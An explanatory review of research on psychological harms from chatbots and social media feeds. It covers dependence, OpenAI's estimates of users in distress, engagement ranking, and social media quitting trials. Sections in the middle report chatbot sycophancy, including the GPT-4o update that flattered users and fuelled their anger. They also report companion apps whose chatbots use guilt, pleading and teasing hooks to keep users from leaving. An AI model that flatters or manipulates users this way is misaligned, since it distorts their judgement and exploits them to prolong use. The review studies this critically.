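# Psychological Harms from Chatbots and Recommender Systems: Dependence, Anxiety and Simulated Empathy in Crisis

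## What are these systems, and what counts as a psychological harm?

Chatbots and social media feeds are among the most widely used software, and people bring their private lives to both. Psychologists, regulators and the companies that run these services study whether they can damage users' mental health. The concern is that users become dependent on the software, that it worsens anxiety, low mood or delusions, and that using it takes time away from friends, sleep or treatment. Researchers have also reported benefits, such as relief from loneliness, and they disagree about how much, if any, of heavy users' distress the software causes.

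### The systems

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to produce a fitting continuation of the text they are given. Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for any task from fixing code to planning a meal. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a fictional person. The popular companion services together have hundreds of millions of users, according to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025).

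The two labels describe products, but people can use the same product for different purposes, such as asking ChatGPT about a spreadsheet and then about a divorce. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults about companionship and emotional support from AI, 68% used general-purpose systems and only 5% used systems designed for companionship. Research limited to companion apps would therefore miss most of this use.

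A recommender system is the software that chooses which posts or videos appear in a person's feed, and in what order. It doesn't write the content itself. Like a chatbot, it adapts to the user. It does this using clicks and viewing time, while a chatbot bases each reply on what the user has typed so far in the conversation. Many chatbot products also store details from earlier chats.

Companies also judge both kinds of system partly by whether people come back. ChatGPT's use is usually reported as a number of weekly users, which *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) put at more than 400 million. Engagement optimisation means tuning a system to increase clicks, replies, viewing time or return visits. A company can publish its number of weekly users without doing this, so the figure alone does not show what the company trained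 its model to do.

### Heavy use, habit, dependence and addiction

Each study sets its own threshold for heavy use. Phang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, selected people who on at least one day were among the top 1,000 senders of messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation. These users are a very small fraction of the public. OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). We can infer little about that small group from the average. We can also infer little from a three-hour session alone, because a student revising for an exam could easily have one.

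A habit is something a person does without deciding to each time, usually on a cue such as waking up or being bored, and it may be harmless. Dependence is feeling a need for the system and distress without it, or continuing to use it despite little benefit or some harm. Kirk and colleagues explain dependence using a distinction from the psychology of reward between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two normally go together, but sometimes a person keeps seeking out something they enjoy less and less. In rare cases this seriously damages health and livelihood, as with gambling. The milder and more common result is displacement, where the activity takes the place of sleep, exercise or time with other people.

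Clinical addiction is a diagnosis. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder. A diagnosis of gaming disorder requires that a person loses control over gaming, gives it growing priority over other activities and continues despite bad consequences. The pattern must cause significant impairment and normally last at least a year. The manual has no equivalent entry for chatbots or social media. People who call themselves addicted in a survey are describing how they feel about their use. Kirk and colleagues cite a figure that half of Americans say they are addicted to their phones, but it is unlikely that half the country would meet criteria like these.

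"Dependent" is just as ambiguous. Rainie and Anderson (2026) reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 39% of language model users in a May 2026 US poll said they were growing overly dependent. But the question was about relying on the model for answers instead of thinking for oneself, and a person could agree with that without feeling any attachment to the chatbot.

A system has caused psychological harm only if the person ends up worse off than they would have been without it. This comparison is difficult to make. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is in distress while using it, but the chatbot may have had no part in causing that distress. It may have helped, or made things worse.

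### How researchers score wellbeing

Most studies rely on short questionnaires. The same few recur throughout this literature.

| Scale | What it covers | Usual range | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, eight-item version (ULS-8) | Feeling left out, isolated or without company | 1 to 4 (average of items) | More loneliness |
| Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) | Relatives and friends a person sees, confides in or can call on | 0 to 5 (average of items) | More social contact, so here high is good |
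| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, including thoughts of self-harm | 0 to 27 (total) | More severe symptoms; 10 is a common threshold for further assessment |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety over the past two weeks | 0 to 21 (total) | More severe symptoms; 10 is again a common threshold |
| Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) | Emotional need for another party; psychologists wrote it for human relationships | 1 to 5 (average of items) | Stronger emotional dependence |
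| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | Signs of compulsive or damaging use | 1 to 5 (average of items) | More problematic use |

None of these scores is a diagnosis. In a large sample, a difference too small to notice in daily life can still be statistically significant. Loneliness and social contact are also separate, since a person can feel less lonely while seeing fewer people. In the trial that Phang and colleagues describe, participants on the whole were less lonely and socialised less after four weeks of using ChatGPT.

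### What each kind of study can show

If someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day is lonely, the loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, or the hours with the chatbot may have made them lonely. Something else, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, may instead have caused both.

A cross-sectional study measures use and wellbeing only once, so it cannot show which affects the other. The JED Foundation, a US mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. Those who turned to AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the foundation, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether pupils already in distress turn to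 AI. The psychologist Anne Maheux suspects that both happen, based on preliminary data from other studies. Cause and effect are harder than usual to separate in this survey because it asked about use *during distress*, and people with more distress have more occasions for such use.

A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so it can show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. If loneliness rises only after chatbot use does, it is less likely to have caused that use. A third factor could still explain both, since a divorce might lengthen someone's chats in March and leave them lonely by June. Phang and colleagues faced this problem when they tracked heavy voice users over three months. A few users' conversations grew steadily more emotional, others' grew less so, and most barely changed. The researchers knew too little about these users' lives to say whether the model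 or outside events caused the shifts.

A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that the groups are alike on average at the start and later differences between them can be attributed to the condition. For the ChatGPT trial, OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Each participant used a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, an engaging voice or an emotionally distant voice) and one of three instructions (to discuss personal topics, practical topics or anything they liked).

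Phang and colleagues found that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and with less social contact, and the heaviest users also showed rises in emotional dependence and problematic use. This does not establish that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants chose their own hours. As in a one-off survey, lonelier people may have chosen to use ChatGPT more. Loneliness fell overall, but everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group to show whether it would have fallen anyway over the four weeks. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, too late to detect any jump in the opening days.

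### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census, about their use of AI before enrolling them in a trial. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people did it more, and heavy users of AI in general were eleven times as likely to have done it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same percentages, but they come from the same survey and so are not independent confirmation. The people surveyed had also agreed to talk to an AI every weekday for a month, or nearly so, and may have been keener on AI than other UK adults, even if the sample matched the census on age or sex.

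Newer figures from the United States are similar. In a 2026 poll, 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with language models, and a third of those, or about 9% of online adults, considered the AI a friend, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). Chatbot use of every kind has also been growing. The Pew Research Center put it at 49% of US adults in June 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Rainie and Anderson found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Weekly use should be lower than overall use, so the gap must come from differences in the samples or the wording of the questions.

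The wording matters even more for young people. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published its latest research in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the past six months, against 64% of adults, but only 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or someone to talk to. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people in several countries and found that 33% had an AI companion, while around 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. In the JED Foundation's survey, nearly two thirds had an AI companion.

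Countries and age groups differ, but the spread from 9% to two thirds mostly reflects what each question counts. The JED figure covers pupils who use AI either as a companion or when they are stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. One 17-year-old told NPR that she asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too many. She might well count as seeking support under that question, but she probably wouldn't tell Ofcom that she uses a chatbot for company.

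Surveys count how many people have ever used a chatbot in a particular way, or do so weekly, but they don't measure how much chatbot use is emotional. To study this, Phang and colleagues used software to sort over 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a question for a language model to answer, such as whether the chatbot used a pet name or whether the user was seeking support. Five broad classifiers first screened each conversation for themes such as loneliness and dependence, and the finer ones ran only where a relevant theme turned up.

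OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes emotional engagement as rare in real-world use. Among about 6,000 heavy voice users, most almost never triggered a given classifier for signs of it, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The paper's description is fair for English-language use of ChatGPT in late 2024, but it can't be applied to companion chatbots, whose customers come for emotional engagement.

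The same project shows how self-selection can mislead. On the live service, most classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, text conversations contained more emotional cues when OpenAI averaged across messages. Many people who choose to speak to ChatGPT probably already want emotional conversations, which would make voice seem to draw out emotion.

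### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week and reports test scores for the safety of the model's replies. The head counts below apply those percentages to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The counts for suicidal planning and for psychosis or mania come from the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*; the count for attachment uses the same calculation.

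| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate people per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

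Psychosis is a disturbance of thinking, belief and perception in which a person loses touch with reality. Mania brings very high energy, grandiose ideas and little need for sleep. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

OpenAI got these numbers by writing detailed guides to each kind of conversation, having outside clinicians review its definitions, and using an automated system to flag matching conversations. The attachment guide is meant to separate healthy engagement from exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Such attachment is close to dependence in the sense above and very different from heavy use.

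Anything this rare is hard to count accurately because false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test catches 99% of cases but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among a million people, it would find 99 of the 100 who are ill and also flag about 10,000 who are not. OpenAI makes the same point and accepts some false positives in order to miss fewer real cases. It gives no error rates for its estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods change. The estimates could be too high, or too low if many people in danger never say anything explicit. They appear to be the company's most recent figures of this kind.

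Even perfect counts would not show whether the service caused the harm. A service with 800 million users will include many people who are suicidal or psychotic for unrelated reasons, and OpenAI has no matching group of non-users to compare them with. Trials are little help because these outcomes are so rare. Among 1,000 typical users, one or two would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and on average fewer than one would show signs of psychosis or mania. Evidence about the gravest outcomes therefore has to come mostly from case reports, medical records and court files, which involve no random assignment.

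## Why would a system built to please people leave them worse off?

Companies tune feeds and chatbots using signals they can see within seconds, such as what a person clicked, how long they stayed and whether they gave a reply a thumbs-up. They can rarely tell whether the person is better off after a month with the product. Tuning on these signals often works, because people tend to choose and praise things that do them some good. It fails when something gets a click or a good rating but leaves the person worse off, as can happen when a post provokes a furious reply or a chatbot assures someone that a family row was entirely the other side's fault.

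### How a feed ranks posts

An engagement-ranked feed starts from a pool of posts that the user could see. For each post, the software predicts from past behaviour how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking it or replying. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set for that action, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

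*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes what two platforms predicted about their users. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it.

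The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company gives likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10, because replies keep conversations going.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score | Chance the reader feels worse | Score after subtracting that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A hostile post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

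The photo scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.30, and the hostile post scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 0.65. The hostile post goes to the top even though the reader is four times as likely to like the photo. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one.

Subtracting the chance that each post leaves the reader feeling worse reverses the order. The company must still decide how heavily to weigh bad feelings against replies. With these numbers, any weight above about 0.78 puts the photo first. The company also needs to predict those feelings, which means asking people about them. Every session produces new clicks, but platforms rarely have survey answers. Milli and colleagues give this as the reason engagement remains the main target.

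### What Twitter's ranking favoured

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to find out what a real engagement-ranked feed promotes. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including what emotion the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

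The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the opposing political side | not asked | +0.24 |
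| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the theory that people must enjoy a platform to keep coming back. Readers did feel slightly happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Overall, Twitter's users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better than the newest tweets. The exception was politics, where the algorithm picked angrier tweets that people said they wanted less. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed, so a company judging the feed only by time spent would have seen no problem.

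Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the tweets by what each person said they wanted. The resulting selection was happier and less angry, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want is an improvement on counting clicks, but people can want things that are bad for them or for others. The audit covered only about twenty tweets per person and recorded reactions straight after reading, so it can't show whether any of the anger lasted.

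### Experiments that re-ranked real feeds

Several newer experiments changed people's everyday feeds for weeks or months. Northwestern University (2026) describes one on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The engagement-based feed amplified contentious posts and moral outrage. People with a chronological feed, or with one designed to show more varied content, saw less of both and still had a good experience.

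In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative.

The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), also measured wellbeing. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months, and tested five alternatives to the platforms' own rankings. One moved up posts that showed compassion or curiosity and moved down insults and outrage, while another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Wellbeing did not change, and participants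 reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford quotes Stray as saying the team does not know why X was different.

The trial found no effect on wellbeing, but this is weaker evidence than the trial's size suggests. The researchers designed the new rankings mainly to reduce political hostility, and the extension did not work on phones, where participants could keep scrolling through their usual feeds. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever makes a feed angrier also makes its readers unhappy for long. Researchers need separate evidence to establish whether engagement-ranked feeds make people anxious or depressed.

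### How chatbots learn to agree

Companies also use people's reactions to tune chatbots, which write replies rather than sort existing posts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has learned to continue text and trains it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

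Companies commonly learn what people like by showing someone two replies to the same message and asking which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends on the gap between the two replies' reward scores, r(A) and r(B):

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

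Suppose that when two replies are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one that takes the user's side 55% of the time (another invented figure). The reward model will learn to score that reply about 0.2 higher. Reinforcement learning then favours the higher-scoring reply whenever the choice comes up, so unless other reward signals counteract this, the finished chatbot may take the user's side far more than 55% of the time.

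The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Rating single replies makes it hard to catch because the rater judges a message on the spot and never learns what happened afterwards. Other people affected by a reply also have no way to rate it, so if a chatbot persuades someone that they owe their sister no apology, the sister's view isn't counted.

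### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made the problem worse in some cases.

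Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model did well on the company's standard tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage patterns with other people's. These users liked the new model. OpenAI gave their approval more weight than its testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

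By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed that signal alone. The episode does clearly show that users' approval in a short trial did not reveal the problem. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The company later added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release.

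### What sycophancy does to people's judgement

Sycophancy appeared in models from several companies, not just in one bad update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 11,587 personal questions and statements. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

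This headline number is easy to misread. For ordinary requests for advice, the paper gives the excess as 48% and plots it as a gap above a human rate of 39%, which would put the models at about 87%, more than double the human rate. But the calculation leaves out replies that took no explicit side, which made up more than two thirds of the typical model's replies to such requests.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that for this test they made each model give a verdict with no explanation. Chatbots don't normally give advice this way.

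In ordinary use, sycophancy can be much harder to spot. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model did not tell him he was right, but replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable"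 or as the opposite.

After the live chats, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to make amends, for instance by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where feeling right rose by 62% and 43% and willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

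People also preferred the chatbot that flattered them. In the live chats, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers only to this stated intention to return, which is much weaker than feeling a need for the chatbot.

The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's stance can change what people think of their own conduct after a single conversation. It is less certain that the change is for the worse. The researchers compared an approving chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guiltier than they otherwise would. The live chats also dealt with ambiguous conflicts, in which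 some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study measured intentions straight afterwards, so we don't know how many people went on to apologise.

In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted the causal finding and called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on user preference, but questioned the method. Replying to the letter, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is ideal, since people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and it is still unknown whether a close friend would be more or less agreeable than a stranger. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the models are also old by now.

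### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Sycophancy may increase use of a chatbot without the company having aimed for that. Some replies from companion chatbots look much more like direct attempts to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. On three chat services, between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the rate could exceed half in the longest conversations.

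The researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty or hinted at a secret.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
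| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish, the exception, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its result shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave without pressing them to stay.

The researchers tested these replies by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Participants who got a plain goodbye stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Other tactics, such as pleading with the user not to leave or pretending to grab the user's arm, had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the plain goodbye.

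De Freitas and colleagues report that the tactics produced up to 14 times more engagement, but the starting point was close to zero and the best tactic gained less than a minute and a half. The reasons people stayed are more troubling. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained much of the extra typing after the other tactics. Enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of people who kept typing, three quarters were still telling the chatbot that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

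In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it. This should discourage companies from using them, but people are less likely to object to manipulation they don't notice. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at detecting manipulation when it takes the form of a teasing hook, which is also the tactic that keeps them in the app longest.

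The audit recorded what the apps' chatbots wrote but can't show why. A company might have instructed its chatbot to delay goodbyes, or trained it on data that rewarded long chats. A chatbot playing a clingy character might also produce such lines without any instruction. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern either, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps.

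### How far approval can be trusted

AI companies deny that they optimise chatbots for time spent. The best public evidence is again OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, which lists reward signals that include whether users like a reply, but not how long they stay. However, OpenAI also looked at usage patterns in the A/B tests that helped it decide whether to launch. A model that keeps people talking could therefore have an advantage at that stage even if nobody trained it to do so.

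A commercial incentive is not evidence of harm. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, separates observed risks from those researchers infer from companies' commercial interests, and treats the inferred ones as hypotheses to test. In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) propose a loop in which agreeable replies keep vulnerable people talking for longer, which leaves them lonelier and more dependent. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people said they would return to the flattering chatbot, which supports one part of this loop. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that research has not established direct causal links between chatbot use and the most serious reported outcomes.

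Companies can also reply that warmth is useful and that a cold chatbot would be little better. Someone who blames themselves for a friend's death may need reassurance, which may well be true. But a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with the user. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a friendly and a machine-like style. The style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, whereas taking their side had a large one. This suggests that a company could make a chatbot less sycophantic while keeping it kind.

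The companies' best defence is that people often do approve of what benefits them. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Twitter's users slightly preferred the feed the algorithm chose. Approval should be most reliable when people can soon check the result, as with a recipe or code. It is less reliable when the drawbacks appear later. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, found that the appeal of chatbots that invite a personal bond faded over weeks of use, which a rating on the first day would not show.

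People can also be wrong about what they have gained. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a study in which Jason Burton and colleagues compared several ways of ranking a feed. Participants rated the engagement-based feed as more insightful than the others, but it left them with the least accurate beliefs. People can misjudge advice too. Cheng and colleagues' participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so asking them to rate its honesty would not have exposed the flattery.

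## Do engagement-ranked feeds make people anxious or depressed?

Adults who give up Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks feel slightly better on average, and the experiments showing this are fairly convincing. It is much less clear that feed ranking is responsible. Someone who leaves Facebook loses the ranking and also their friends' photos, the arguments in the comments and a reason to pick up the phone. To isolate the ranking, researchers have to keep people on the app and change only which posts they see. Trials that did this and measured wellbeing have not detected a change in wellbeing.

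### Paying people to leave

In the first large trial, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Among 1,637 people, leaving Facebook improved an index of wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations.

Two of the same economists then led a trial about 20 times as large, working with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. All were American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. In September 2020 the researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election. They offered the rest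 $25 to stay off it for the first week only.

The trial therefore measured the effect of quitting for five extra weeks. Because everyone had agreed to quit for a while, the two groups were less likely to differ in what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. If scores follow a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the Facebook effect.

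The evidence is weaker for anxiety and depression than for happiness, which improved most on both platforms. Among Facebook users, depression improved by 0.039 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.028, and the change in anxiety could easily have been due to chance. Among Instagram users, neither change was clearly different from zero. Even the combined Instagram score was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes in their plan, most of which were political.

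Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall. Those who left Instagram spent all of the 20 minutes they saved on other apps. The trial therefore compared each platform with other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, and giving up every feed at once might have a larger effect. The Instagram result also suggests that something about Instagram was worse than whatever replaced it, because its users gained no extra time offline.

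When Allcott and colleagues split the Instagram users by age and sex, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations, and every other group improved by less than half as much. This fits a common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the differences between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. On Facebook, people over 35 benefited most.

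Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the trial. Those who did were willing to quit for $25 a week, so the results may not apply to the people who would find quitting hardest.

### Pooling the smaller trials

In many smaller experiments, researchers have asked people, mostly students, to cut down on social media or stop using it. A meta-analysis combines the results of such experiments into a weighted average, usually written as *g*, which is the difference between the groups measured in standard deviations.

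The newest meta-analysis, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, covers 35 experiments, most lasting one to three weeks, with 7,160 people in total. Restricting social media reduced symptoms of depression (*g* = 0.22) and anxiety (*g* = 0.19). An effect of 0.22 would move about nine people in 100 from worse than the old average to better than it. Two meta-analyses from 2025 found similar effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials and found a reduction of 0.25 in depression symptoms. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) found a gain in wellbeing of 0.17.

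But another review, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), considered only complete breaks. It found no significant benefit for positive emotions, negative emotions or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost. The newest meta-analysis found its largest effect on wellbeing (*g* = 0.36), so it doesn't support one possible explanation for the conflicting results, that breaks relieve symptoms of depression without changing how people feel about life in general.

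Researchers also disagree about whether longer breaks help more. In the review of complete breaks, four weeks was no better than one, while the 2026 meta-analysis linked longer restrictions to greater relief from depression. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies in 2024 and concluded that the effect was no different from zero. But Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed those studies by length of restriction and found benefits. Length could plausibly matter, because someone who has gone a day without an app may mostly notice missing it.

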